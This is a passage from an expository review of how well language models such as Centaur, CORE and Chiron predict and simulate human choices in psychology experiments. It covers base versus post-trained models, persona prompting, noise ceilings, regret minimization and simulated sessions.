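CORE beat the Transformer in all 62 studies. Part of this advantage comes from the text format, because CORE used phonemes and the Transformer used byte-pair tokens. Switching CORE to byte-pair tokens made it worse by 7,014, about a tenth of the 66,471 gap between the models, so most of the difference must come from how the two models work. Of the parts removed from CORE, stacked layers mattered most. Storing prediction errors, the idea CORE shares with Rescorla-Wagner, mattered least, at 0.007 per choice.

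Binz and Schulz also compared the two models by marginal likelihood, which averages a model's likelihood over all its parameter values, weighted by how plausible each was before seeing the data. A very flexible model spreads its probability over many datasets, so it does badly on this measure unless the flexibility improves its fit enough to compensate. BIC gives a rough approximation of the same quantity. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025), for instance, uses minus half the BIC to estimate its logarithm. Binz and Schulz used a closer approximation. The negative log marginal likelihood was 3,498,133 for CORE and 4,592,031 for the Transformer, so CORE did better on this measure too. They didn't compute it for Centaur, because it is unclear how to account for pretraining.

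CORE also predicted choices better than Centaur, in 47 of the 62 studies and by 0.21 per choice overall, with about 150,000 times fewer parameters. However, this comparison is less even than the one with the Transformer. The paper describes no retraining of Centaur on the new transcripts. Centaur had learned from hand-written transcripts in a different format, and only from the experiments in Psych-101. The test included experiments that were new in Psych-201, such as the moral dilemmas, and CORE had trained on other people's sessions from all of them. Centaur may have had an advantage on the older experiments, because Binz and Schulz drew a new test set that could include people from its training data.

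The one-layer version of CORE gives some idea of how much these differences disadvantaged Centaur. According to Binz and Schulz, a single layer can recognise familiar tokens but can't learn during a session how outcomes depend on choices. It still predicted the test choices better than Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter model that can follow feedback and that beat most cognitive models on Psych-101. That should not happen on a test that suited both models equally. Fine-tuning Llama on the same transcripts as CORE, and scoring both over the same 26 keys, would show how much of the gap remains.

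## Which language models fit best, and whether personal details help

Centaur and CORE learned from human choices, but most researchers who want a stand-in for participants use an existing language model without further training. They usually pick a chat assistant because assistants are easy to prompt. Binz and colleagues used Psych-201 to test whether this is a good choice. They compared base models of several sizes from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with post-trained versions of the same models, scoring each by NLL on up to 100 held-out participants per experiment.

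### Base models and their post-trained versions

The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. The table gives the average effect size, Cohen's d, for each kind of post-training. A positive d means post-training made the predictions worse.

| Kind of post-training | Average d |
|---|---|
| Training to reason | 0.14 |
| Instruction-tuning | 0.11 |
| Training to process images | 0.07 |

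These effects are small. In the comparison of Centaur with Llama, the standard deviation of the scores was about 0.7. With the same spread, a d of 0.14 would raise the NLL by about 0.10, which lowers the probability a model typically gives to the person's choice by about 9%.

The effect of instruction-tuning is larger in newer models, at least in the Qwen family, the only one whose generations Binz and colleagues compared. The average d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same generations, so the instruction-tuned models may also have improved, even though the gap between the two widened.

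Newer base models tended to do better, but the best model overall was the 72-billion-parameter base model from an older generation, Qwen2.5. Alibaba has not released base models that large in its latest generations, so a researcher who wants a base model may have to choose between a large older one and a smaller newer one.

Post-training reduced models' fit to human choices most in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language, and in reasoning. In the experiment where people judge whether strings are English words, one participant pressed the key for "not a word" when shown "seaplane". A model trained to answer correctly will tend to put most of its probability on the other key. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models predict people's choices well in psycholinguistic tasks because they are already models of human language. For reasoning tasks, they suggest that base models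 have learned people's shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers overwrites them.

They did not test this explanation directly. But post-trained models were also less accurate (see the section on scoring), so post-training must change which option a model favours and not only how confident it is.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, point to a known property of reinforcement learning from human feedback that could do this. The training raises a model's reward, which reflects what human raters approve of, while penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. The best solution to that problem is

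p_new(x) ∝ p_base(x) × exp(r(x)/τ)

where r(x) is the reward for answer x and τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that people who have just been cheated in a repeated game retaliate 60% of the time, and that the base model predicts exactly this. If raters prefer forgiveness, so that its reward is higher by 1, and τ is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of forgiveness by e², or about 7.4. The model now gives forgiveness a probability of 0.83 instead of 0.40. Its average NLL rises from 0.67 to 1.14, and its accuracy falls from 60% to 40%. Making the base model more deterministic would have pushed retaliation above 0.6 and left the accuracy at 60%.

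### Evidence from games

The formula also implies that post-training can help where raters approve of what most people do. Shapira and colleagues tested this on 120 pairs of base and post-trained models from 23 families, mainly using 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. In one game, a seller who knows whether a product is good advises a buyer, who decides whether to buy it. Over 20 rounds, the buyer can learn whether to trust the seller.

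They scored the models over the allowed answers only. They dropped a pair from a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the allowed answers, or if neither model's predictions correlated at 0.3 or more with what people did. The base model had the higher correlation in 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons. In bargaining games, the median gap in correlation grew from 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

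Part of this margin came from the format. The post-trained models had received the games in their chat template, which also lowered scores on Psych-201. When both groups received the same plain text, base models won by about 5 to 1 instead of nearly 10 to 1. Rewording the prompt made little difference, even when it told the model to be selfish or emotional.

The result reversed in games played only once, where post-trained models fit people's choices better than base models in 57 of 71 comparisons. They also fit better in 62 of 90 comparisons on choices between lotteries. In the bargaining games, post-trained models fit better in the first round, by 61 comparisons to 32, but base models fit better from the second round onwards, by 82 to 4. In the one-shot games, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the pattern of play in which no player gains by changing strategy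 alone. The average correlation was 0.41 for post-trained models and 0.28 for base models.

This partly conflicts with the Psych-201 result, where post-training made predictions worse in every domain, including risky choice and economic games. One possible reason is that the results use different measures. Correlation ignores whether predictions are too extreme, so a post-trained model could be better at ranking lotteries by how many people take the risk and still have a worse NLL.

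Another possible explanation is that a Psych-201 transcript contains the person's earlier choices, so most of the scored choices are more like the later rounds of a game than the first. A base model is trained only to continue text, which may make it better at picking up how a particular person plays. Neither paper scores the first choices in Psych-201 transcripts separately. If post-trained models predicted those choices better than base models did, and the rest worse, the two results would be consistent.

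The Psych-201 scores may also slightly understate how well reasoning models fit. Binz and colleagues read the probability of each choice directly from the transcript, so these models could not write out their reasoning first. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, found that written reasoning made models more like people in one task. Players sample four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%, then try to identify the 90% button. People succeeded in about 61% of games. In the eight models tested with and without long reasoning, reasoning cut the losses from misjudging the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but cut the losses from sampling the wrong buttons by only 3.0.

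Guiomar and colleagues compared how models and people play. A model can match people's success rate without predicting which button a particular person will press, so we can't infer from its results on this task how it would score on Psych-201.

### When a model returns only text

All the models in the Psych-201 and Shapira comparisons have downloadable parameters, so researchers can read every probability. Many leading commercial models are available only through a service that returns text and, at most, the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Their developers don't usually release the base versions either. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compares how people and language models describe abstract concepts, could therefore test the effect of instruction-tuning only on small open models. Two base models were closer to people than their instruction-tuned versions were, but the base models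 needed worked examples to follow the task. Changing those examples shifted the mix of properties the base models produced by 6 to 8 percentage points.

Without a model's probabilities, researchers have to sample its answers and count them, which takes much more computation. When the probabilities are available, one pass through about 6,000 transcripts gives a prediction for each of the 992,867 held-out choices in Psych-101. Sampling requires the model to generate answers at every choice, and collecting 20 for each would take almost 20 million answers.

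The estimates are also rough, especially for unlikely choices. If a model gives an option a probability of 0.1, the option has a 12% chance of not appearing in 20 answers. The estimated probability is then 0, and the NLL is infinite if the person chose that option. A researcher can avoid this by adding a small count to every option, but the score then depends partly on the size of that count.

Many studies take only a few samples from each model and don't compute likelihoods. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which tests models on two-option questions about invented words, collected three answers per question and compared the majority answer with each participant's. In its two experiments, GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times on only 32% and 36% of the questions, while random guessing would do so on 25%. A majority vote counts a 2–1 split the same as a unanimous answer, so it discards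 most of the information the samples give about the model's uncertainty.

Sampling lets researchers compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread among people. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) did this for 20 models, using economic games and personality questionnaires. Among the best-performing models, the general-purpose ones reproduced only 53% to 70% of the standard deviation of human answers, compared with 93% for Centaur. Centaur ranked second of the 20 at matching the distribution of people's answers, but eighteenth at predicting individuals.

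Some of that difference may come from scoring models on their answers instead of the probabilities they assign. Suppose 70% of people choose A. A model that always answers A matches a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. A model that answers A 70% of the time matches only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), although it reproduces the population's split exactly. Centaur also ranked low partly because most of the tasks were very different from the experiments it was trained on.

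### Describing the participant

An easier way to make an assistant more like a particular person is to tell it who that person is, which is called persona prompting. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) lists nine common forms, such as telling the model "You are a..." or giving it an interview with the person. Binz and colleagues used the interview form on Psych-201. Before each transcript, they added questions and answers about the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results, when these were available.

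Personal details made almost no difference. The effect on NLL ranged from d = −0.02 (slightly worse) for a small instruction-tuned Llama model to d = 0.02 (slightly better) for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model. If the standard deviation is again 0.7, the largest gain is about 0.014 per choice. Binz and colleagues also analysed developmental experiments separately, because behaviour is known to change with age, and still found no real benefit.

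One likely reason is that a model can already infer a person's habits from the choices in the transcript, so knowing their age adds little. The result is therefore strong evidence against adding personal details for one-step prediction, but weaker evidence against adding them when there are no earlier choices, such as when planning a new study. Even then, age or nationality may not help much in predicting how someone plays a slot machine.

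Survey researchers usually have no such record of choices, and their results with personas are mixed. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that personas help most on questions where people disagree, because a model's default answer is good enough where they agree. The persona's contents also matter. In BehaviorBench, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 predicted 30.7% of people's answers to a personality questionnaire from demographic details, and 49.0% when it had each person's answers to all the other questions instead.

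Some researchers go further and build a "digital twin", a model prompted with extensive material about one person. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), twins that Park and colleagues built from interviews reached a normalised accuracy of 0.83 on a large social survey, against 0.74 for a version given only demographic details. Normalised accuracy is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again. On economic games, the twins scored 0.66. The results were weaker in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a larger set of studies. Its twins' answers correlated with the real people's at only 0.20 on average, and were only modestly more accurate than the same model's answers without the personal material.

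### Chiron

Chiron, released in November 2026, is the strongest evidence so far that a model can learn to use personal information. Ye, Huo and colleagues made it by fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model (*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, 2026). It reads some of a person's questionnaire answers, essays or social-media posts and predicts answers that the researchers have hidden. For instance, it might read that someone plans tomorrow's tasks before bed, then predict their answer to a question about how often they plan ahead.

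It was also trained to estimate 109 psychological traits, such as conscientiousness, from the same records, and to reproduce the averages and spread of people's answers in published experiments.

Ye and colleagues compared Chiron with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the original Qwen model. Every model received the same records and questions. Its score was the share of hidden answers it got right, averaged over 29 domains, most of which were questionnaires.

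| Test | Chiron | The four other models |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 domains | 0.504 | 0.382–0.418 |
| New people, 25 domains used in prediction training | 0.522 | 0.389–0.425 |
| 4 domains left out of prediction training | 0.391 | 0.312–0.370 |

Models from the three commercial developers scored between 0.393 and 0.418, and Chiron did best in 28 of the 29 domains. But Chiron was trained on as many as 12,000 other people's answers to the same questionnaire, while the other models were given only the records of the person whose answers they were predicting. Some of Chiron's advantage may therefore come from training on how people usually answer each item. Ye and colleagues could have estimated how much by comparing Chiron with a table of the most common answers, or with a regression on the person's other answers, but on this test they compared it only with language models.

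The smaller lead on the four left-out domains suggests the same conclusion. For three of these domains, Chiron's training to estimate traits also included answers from about 2,000 other people, so the questionnaires were not entirely new to it.

Its best domain, with an accuracy of 0.887, should be considered separately because nobody observed the choices being predicted. A language model extracted statements about habits and preferences from people's blogs, hid a quarter of them and turned each hidden statement into a multiple-choice question. The hidden answers are therefore a language model's interpretation of what the bloggers wrote.

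Training on published experiments addresses the narrow spread of simulated responses that Huang and colleagues found. Because Cohen's d is measured in standard deviations, a model whose simulated participants vary half as much as real people will double the apparent size of an effect. In 15 studies left out of training, the average error in d was 0.224 for Chiron, 0.798 for the original Qwen model, and between 1.254 and 3.895 for the three leading models.

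Chiron's accuracy of 0.504 can't be compared with Centaur's NLL of 0.44, because both the measures and the tasks differ. Psychologists write several questionnaire items to measure the same trait, so one answer helps predict the others, and they hope people will give the same answers a month later. A choice in a bandit task depends on what the machines have just paid out. Someone who chose A two trials ago may choose B now because A didn't pay out, and information about their personality can't predict when that will happen. A model has to follow the feedback to predict the next choice, but Ye and colleagues' prediction test doesn't require this.

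Personal information may still help with such choices if it comes from similar behaviour. In the study by Asano and colleagues, a person's choices in one task improved predictions of the same person's choices in another. On Psych-201, questionnaire results added almost nothing once the model could read the choices. A more useful test of Chiron's approach would be to give a model someone's questionnaire answers and score only its predictions of their first few choices in a learning task, when the transcript contains little information about them.

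## How well any model could do

A perfect model of human choices would still have an NLL well above 0, because people don't always choose alike in the same situation. In the lottery example, suppose that 70% of people take the certain 3 points and that nothing in the transcript shows which people will. The best model gives that option a probability of 0.7 every time. Its NLL is −ln 0.7, or 0.357, on 70% of the choices and −ln 0.3, or 1.204, on the rest, so its average is

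0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611

As the section on scoring showed, any other probability does worse.

In general, the average NLL has two parts:

average NLL = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is how often people choose an option, q is the probability the model gives it, and the sums cover all the options. The first part, the entropy, depends only on the people, so a better model can reduce only the second part, which is 0 when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies and positive otherwise.

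The noise ceiling is the score when the second part is 0. For NLL, this is the lowest score a model can reach, although the name comes from measures where higher is better. In the lottery example, a perfect model has a pseudo-R² of 0.12 (1 − 0.611/0.693). If people split 90 to 10, it would be 0.53. A pseudo-R² of 0.12 could therefore be the best possible score on one problem and a poor score on another.

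The ceiling also depends on what information the model is given. Suppose the 70% are people who always play safe and the 30% are people who always gamble. The ceiling is still 0.611 for a model given only the lottery, but it is close to 0 if the model is also given a few of the person's earlier choices. Brain researchers face the same issue. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026), the ceiling covers everything predictable from whatever stays fixed within a trial. According to the paper, someone interested only in what most brains share would need a lower ceiling.

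### Repeated problems and agreement between people

The most direct way to estimate the ceiling on a model's performance is to give a person the same problem twice. If the person takes the safe option with probability p each time, independently, the two answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.7 this is 0.58, so a match rate of 58% implies that no model can achieve an expected log loss below 0.611 nats per choice. The normalised accuracy used for digital twins makes a similar correction for people's inconsistency.

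This calculation works for one problem at a time but can give the wrong answer when applied to an average over many. Suppose people always repeat their answer on half of the problems and flip a coin on the other half. The overall match rate is 75%, which implies a p of 0.85 and a ceiling of 0.416. The true ceiling is the average of 0 and 0.693, or 0.347. A researcher therefore needs enough repeats of each problem to treat it separately, but with that many repeats people may remember their earlier answers.

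*Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier experiment that repeated identical games of the horizon task. Some of the variability in people's choices was consistent across repeats, but much of it was not. Luo and colleagues point out that repeating a game keeps only the game itself the same. The person may have played different games in between, gradually changed strategy or had other things on their mind, so some of the apparent randomness may have causes that the experiment didn't control.

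The second method compares different people on the same problem. A researcher splits the sample in half and uses the choice frequencies in one half to predict the other. With 50 people in each half and two options, sampling error adds about 0.01 to the NLL, so the estimate is slightly too pessimistic. Scoring the frequencies on the same people who produced them gives an estimate that is too optimistic by a similar amount, so the ceiling lies between the two estimates.

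*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) put lower and upper bounds of this kind on accuracy. Ten people saw the same pairs of sentences and chose one from each pair. The lower bound was the accuracy of predicting each person's choice from the majority vote of the other nine, and the upper bound used the majority of all ten. The lower bound can be much too low. If the group splits five to five, removing any one person leaves a five-to-four majority for the other answer, so the method predicts all ten choices wrongly. *Controversial stimuli* (2019), a study of image recognition, avoided counting votes by averaging the other people's probability judgements.

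The lookup table for the grammar-judgement task is in effect an estimate of this second kind. It scored slightly better than Centaur, even though Centaur also received each person's earlier answers as input, so Centaur fell short of a score that is certainly achievable.

### Why learning tasks are harder

Both methods need several choices made in the same situation, and in a learning task the situation includes everything that has happened so far. In a two-armed bandit that pays 1 or 0, each trial has four possible combinations of choice and payoff. After eight trials there are 4⁸, or 65,536, possible histories, more than the number of participants in Psych-101, and after twenty there are over a trillion. A researcher could group similar histories, for example by counting wins on each machine, but that assumes the order of the wins doesn't matter, and whether it matters is one of the things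 researchers test theories of learning to find out.

For this reason, Binz and colleagues estimated a ceiling for only two of the experiments in Psych-101, the lottery dataset choices13k and an experiment on choices between payments at different times. Centaur substantially exceeded the estimated ceiling in both. This was possible because the standard estimate assumes that predictions are based only on the current problem, while Centaur also used the person's earlier answers. When Binz and colleagues had it predict each response independently, it reached only about half of the estimated ceiling.

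The estimate for the payment experiment is also doubtful because, according to Oh and Gobet, each offer depended on the person's previous answer. The trials were therefore not independent, and each offer carried some information about the person.

### Flexible models trained on large datasets

A third method is to train a very flexible model on as many choices as possible and use its score on held-out data as the estimate. The model can learn from similar histories, so the histories don't have to match exactly. Oh and Gobet describe two large examples. In one, researchers trained a network on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of a four-in-a-row game, and the network exposed systematic failures in an existing model of how people plan. In the other, a network trained on about 13,000 lottery problems learned regularities that none of the 21 existing theories captured.

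Luo and colleagues applied the method to the horizon task, using 169,376 games by 1,392 people. They wanted to know whether choices in long games are more random or only look that way because the usual model is too simple. That model has three parameters: a bonus for the less familiar machine, a preference for one side and the amount of decision noise. They compared it with seven neural networks, which also received the player's identity. They trained on 80% of each person's games and tested on 10%, so the result is a ceiling for predicting people whose other games were in the training data.

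The simple model had an NLL of 0.543 on the first free choice. The networks scored between 0.426 and 0.477, and even the weakest, with only two hidden units, was clearly better than the simple model. Much of what the simple model treats as noise is therefore predictable. However, the networks predicted 81.9% of choices correctly in short games and 75.9% in long ones, and the simple model had about the same gap. Luo and colleagues conclude that the extra variability in long games is not just a result of using too simple a model.

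This is reasonable evidence, but it can't prove that the rest is random. A trained model's score shows only that a model can do at least that well, because its error always includes the second part of the NLL, and nobody knows how large that part is. A better network, more data or more information could reduce it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure gaze, small movements, attention or boredom, any of which might influence a choice predictably.

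Two of their tests show how such an estimate can be too low. In one, they trained the networks on only the first game each person played, about 1,100 games in all. The networks were then less accurate on average than the three-parameter model, at 82.8% against 88.1% in short games and 75.3% against 76.7% in long ones. These differences may be chance, since there were only about 140 test games, but the results give no sign that the networks had reached the highest accuracy possible.

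In the other test, the networks carried information over from one game to the next. This didn't close the gap between short and long games, but the information came only from the four forced trials of each earlier game. It left out the person's free choices, which are the most obvious place to look for a habit.

### Small fine-tuned models as ceiling estimators

Collecting a large dataset for every task is expensive, and most experiments have fewer than a hundred participants. In August 2026, Oh and Gobet proposed using small language models fine-tuned on Psych-101 to estimate ceilings for the kinds of task in that dataset. Fine-tuning the smallest Qwen model took four hours on one graphics processor, compared with about five days for Centaur.

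Oh and Gobet varied the size of the model, the rank of the adapters and the amount of training data separately. If none of these improves the score much, the remaining error is more likely to come from the people than from the model. The eight models they focused on scored almost the same on new participants, although the largest was more than twenty times the size of the smallest. They say this looks like a ceiling.

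They also calculated pseudo-R² for the 34 experiments that have both a cognitive model and a fixed number of options. The table compares the cognitive models with the 14-billion-parameter model.

| Type of task | Experiments | Cognitive models | Fine-tuned 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries and other decisions | 8 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Multi-step tasks, such as the two-step task | 5 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
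| Bandits | 12 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Memory | 4 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Learning categories and cues | 3 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Odd-one-out and serial reaction time | 2 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| All | 34 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

The last column, treated as a ceiling, shows where theories could improve most. The cognitive models for the odd-one-out and reaction-time tasks come close to the ceiling, while those for decisions reach only half of it. But these models use one set of parameters for everybody, so some of each gap comes from ignoring differences between people rather than from a mistake in the theory.

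It is less clear how far to trust the column as a ceiling. The last doubling of the training data still improved the score by 0.008, and a higher adapter rank helped the smallest Qwen model. All the models are also Transformers that Oh and Gobet fine-tuned with the same method on the same transcripts, so they may share a limit unrelated to people. Oh and Gobet acknowledge this and suggest training all the parameters of the smallest models as a check. Another reason for doubt is that CORE beat a Transformer of the same width and depth by 0.11 per choice when both learned from the same experiments.

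A trained model's score is a safe bound on how well any model could do only if nothing in the transcripts or the scoring gives the answers away. In the tile-revealing task, where people uncover squares on a seven-by-seven board, Centaur scored 1.87 but several of the small models scored 0.00, which would mean that they predicted every choice with near certainty. People are hardly that predictable, so the answers probably leaked.

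Oh and Gobet ran two sets of controls to check that the improvement came from learning about human choices. The first set was Hermes and Nemotron models, which their developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions or reason. None beat its base model. The second set was models trained on other kinds of human behaviour. Be.FM, trained on economics papers, games and personality questionnaires, improved slightly on tasks close to its training data. Across all 46 tasks it scored 0.99, worse than the 0.92 of a Llama base model of the same size. The same Llama model scored 0.64 after fine-tuning on Psych-101.

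The other behavioural control, Socrates, was trained to predict how a described person would answer in social-science experiments. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored 15.07, equivalent to giving the typical choice a probability of about one in 3.5 million. Random guessing would do far better, so the answer format probably differed from the one the model was trained on. This makes the result a poor test of whether knowledge of survey answers helps predict choices in a learning task.

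Outside the tasks in Psych-101, the small models' scores spread out, and Oh and Gobet regard their ceiling estimates there as unvalidated. In one arithmetic experiment from Psych-201, seven of the eight models scored between 0.70 and 0.72, slightly worse than the 0.693 expected from guessing, and the largest Qwen model scored 0.66. A researcher who took these scores as a ceiling would wrongly conclude that people's answers were almost random, since Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters, scored 0.55.

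### Finding and repairing the gaps in a theory

A flexible model gives a prediction for every choice, so it can show where a theory fails as well as how much. Oh and Gobet credit this idea, scientific regret minimization, to Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2020). For each choice, the researcher computes

regret = ln(flexible model's probability) − ln(theory's probability)

where both probabilities are for the option the person chose. Suppose a theory gives a probability of 0.3 to each of two choices, and a flexible model gives 0.3 to the first and 0.9 to the second. The theory's NLL is the same for both, but its regret is 0 for the first and ln 3, or 1.10, for the second. The first may simply have been an unlikely choice. The second was predictable, so the theory is missing something. Looking only at a theory's largest errors would mix the two kinds together.

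Binz and colleagues tried this on the product-rating experiment, which had fewer than a hundred participants, far too few to train a flexible model from scratch. They used Centaur instead. Participants compared 96 pairs of products. When one of the four experts approved only one of the two products, that product was the better one 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of the time, depending on the expert. The original study considered three rules, each of which adds up an expert's approvals with fixed weights:

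| Rule | Weights, from best to worst expert |
|---|---|
| Weighted additive | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 |
| Equal weighting | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Take-the-best | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |

In take-the-best, each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, so the best expert who prefers one product decides the matter.

DeepSeek-R1 suggested a rule that counts approvals and uses take-the-best only to break ties. This rule fitted better than all three, but its AIC of 181.7 was still much worse than Centaur's 72.5.

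Binz and colleagues then inspected the ten choices with the highest regret, in which people had followed a better expert against the majority. The rule uses the best expert only to break ties, so no value of its noise parameter could make it favour the products these people picked.

The repaired rule, a weighted average that gives take-the-best a share of σ and equal weighting the rest, brought the AIC down to 71.7. Binz and colleagues take this as evidence that people combine two simple rules, and not that they follow a weighted-additive strategy. The equations don't support that contrast, because averaging two sets of weights gives another set of weights:

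1, 1 − 0.5σ, 1 − 0.75σ, 1 − 0.875σ

The repaired rule is still weighted-additive, but its weights vary from person to person. The comparison is therefore evidence only against the original study's fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

The evidence also comes from few people. Centaur's NLL on this task was 0.062 per choice. If its AIC is twice its total NLL, an AIC of 72.5 corresponds to about 590 choices, or roughly six people. The AIC difference of 0.8 between Centaur and the repaired rule is therefore negligible, although the improvement from 181.7 is large.

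In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) used a program to carry out the whole procedure. It fits a rule, written as computer code, to each participant and collects every choice with a regret of at least 0.05, meaning that Centaur gave the choice a probability at least 5% higher than the rule did. It then sends these choices and the code to Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and asks for an improved rule. The program repeats this five times. Binz and colleagues ran it ten times from each of the three original rules.

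The final rules had an average AIC of 80.72, and the best had 71.73. Several gave extra weight to the best expert, much like the rule the researchers had found by hand. The average is fairer to compare with Centaur's 72.5, because the best rule was selected from thirty attempts and the program scored the rules on the same people whose choices it had used to revise them. Qwen3's training text may also have included descriptions of take-the-best and similar rules, in which case it was partly reproducing the literature. A task that psychologists have studied less would be a harder test.

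Binz and colleagues say the discovered rules predict people at the noise ceiling, but this assumes that Centaur's score is the ceiling. Regret minimization doesn't need that assumption, since Centaur only has to predict some choices better than the theory does. But the method can't reveal a pattern that Centaur also misses, and it can mislead if Centaur's advantage comes from something the theory wasn't meant to cover, such as a person's habit of pressing the same key.

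### What a ceiling does to a comparison

Suppose model X scores 0.632 and model Y scores 0.652 on a two-option task where lower is better and chance is 0.693. If the best possible score is 0.611, X has made 74% of the possible improvement over chance and Y has made 50%, so X is clearly better and little is left to find. If the best possible score is 0.30, X has made 16% and Y 10%. X still beats Y, but both miss most of what is predictable, so looking for a new theory would be more useful than comparing these two.

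*Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) gives similar advice for brain data. A better model may exist if the best one falls short of the ceiling, but if it reaches a low ceiling, the experiment may need to be more sensitive. A more sensitive choice experiment could use problems on which people agree more, or on which the competing theories make different predictions.

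Two models can also have different ceilings on the same choices if they use different information. On choices13k, Centaur could use the person's earlier answers but prospect theory could not, so a lead for Centaur is little evidence about which model describes lottery choices better. When Centaur also had to predict without those answers, both models reached only half of the estimated ceiling, which is a more useful result for theories of how people weigh up a lottery.

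## Letting the model do the task by itself

The scores so far come mostly from one-step prediction, in which the transcript always contains the person's real choices. In simulation, the researcher adds the model's own choices instead, so the model does the whole session without correction. A model can do well at one-step prediction but badly at simulation.

### Why good predictions can produce bad sessions

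Suppose a reversal-learning task has 100 trials, with machine A better for the first 50 and machine B better for the rest, and a participant presses A 54 times and then B 46 times. A rule that always gives a probability of 0.95 to the participant's last choice ignores the payouts. Yet it favours the key the participant pressed on 98 of the 99 trials that follow another choice, and its average NLL is 0.087, compared with 0.693 for guessing.

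When the same rule makes every choice itself, it starts on a random machine and switches about five times, regardless of wins and misses. Over many runs, it presses A half the time on trials 10, 50 and 90, whereas people come to favour A and then move to B. After the first choice, the rule predicted only one choice badly, but that choice was the switch, which the experiment was designed to study.

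One-step prediction and simulation are still closely related. The likelihood used for scoring is also the probability that the model, on its own, would make the same choices as the participant if it got the same payouts. So a model with exactly the right probabilities after every possible history would produce each kind of session as often as people do, and would pass both tests. But one-step prediction tests a model only after histories that people produced, while simulation tests it after histories that its own choices produced, including some that no participant reached.

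*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026), a paper on training language models, traces the problem partly to the training method. At each step of training, the model receives the true text so far, even if its last prediction was wrong. When it later continues its own text, small errors can lead it into situations that its training data didn't cover, where it makes larger errors.

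A model that can apply a rule once may also have trouble applying it repeatedly. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) tested how well language models imitate players who follow particular rules. GPT-5 and DeepSeek Reasoner predicted the next move well when they had the true history, but made errors when they had to continue from their own moves.

A model that picks up personal habits from the transcript is particularly at risk of repeating itself in simulation. If a person has pressed A four times in a row, they probably favour A, and the model should predict another A. When the model generates the choices itself, the four presses may have come from chance, but it still raises its probability for A. The right increase makes simulated participants differ from one another, as people do. If the increase is slightly too large, each repeat makes the next one too likely, and the model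 can end up pressing A for the rest of the session.

### Running a simulated session

Namazova and colleagues describe a typical procedure:

1. Give the model the instructions and the first stimulus.
2. Read its probabilities for the possible choices and draw one at random according to them.
3. Work out the feedback for that choice and add both to the transcript.
4. Repeat until the session ends, then start the next simulated participant with a fresh transcript.

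Sampling at a temperature of 1 means drawing choices according to the model's own probabilities. In the lottery example, if the model gives the certain 3 points a probability of 0.7, about 70% of simulated participants take them. If the researcher always took the most probable option, every simulated participant would take the 3 points.

The third step requires a working copy of the task. In the three-trial bandit session, the person pressed A first, so the data include only A's payout for that trial. If the model presses B instead, the researcher needs a program that stores B's reward rate and draws a payout from it.

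Because the simulated choices no longer correspond to any particular person's choices, the researcher can't score them one by one. Instead, the researcher compares summary measures, such as the share of participants who choose B on each trial after a reversal, with the same measures in human data.

### Simulations by Centaur's developers

Binz and colleagues had Centaur do three tasks by itself and called this a much stronger test than one-step prediction. In the horizon task, Centaur earned 54.12 points on average (SD = 2.89) and people earned 52.78 (SD = 2.90). An equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a chosen margin, supported the conclusion that the two averages differ by less than 3 points (p = 0.02).

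That margin is slightly larger than the standard deviation between people, so the test would accept even fairly large differences. The observed difference of 1.34 points is 0.46 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. Centaur also showed a similar preference for the less familiar machine, which many other language models lack.

In the two-step task, Binz and colleagues looked at how participants differed from one another. Some people's choices look purely model-free, others purely model-based, and others a mixture. Centaur's simulated participants covered the same range, and their distribution had two peaks. A model that always behaved like the average person would have produced a single peak in the middle.

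The third task was a social prediction game, in which participants predict another player's choices in four economic games. The other player is either a person or an artificial agent with matched statistics. Centaur predicted the people with 64% accuracy and the artificial agent with only 35%, and participants in the original study showed the same pattern. This check is useful because a model that was only good at finding patterns might have predicted both. If each prediction was between two options, 35% is worse than guessing, so Centaur was probably predicting human-like choices for an agent that didn't make them.

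### Reversals, the horizon effect and card sorting

Namazova and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion from three tasks of their own. Their reversal task had 100 trials, with reward rates of 80% and 20% that swapped after trial 50. They ran each model 32 times.

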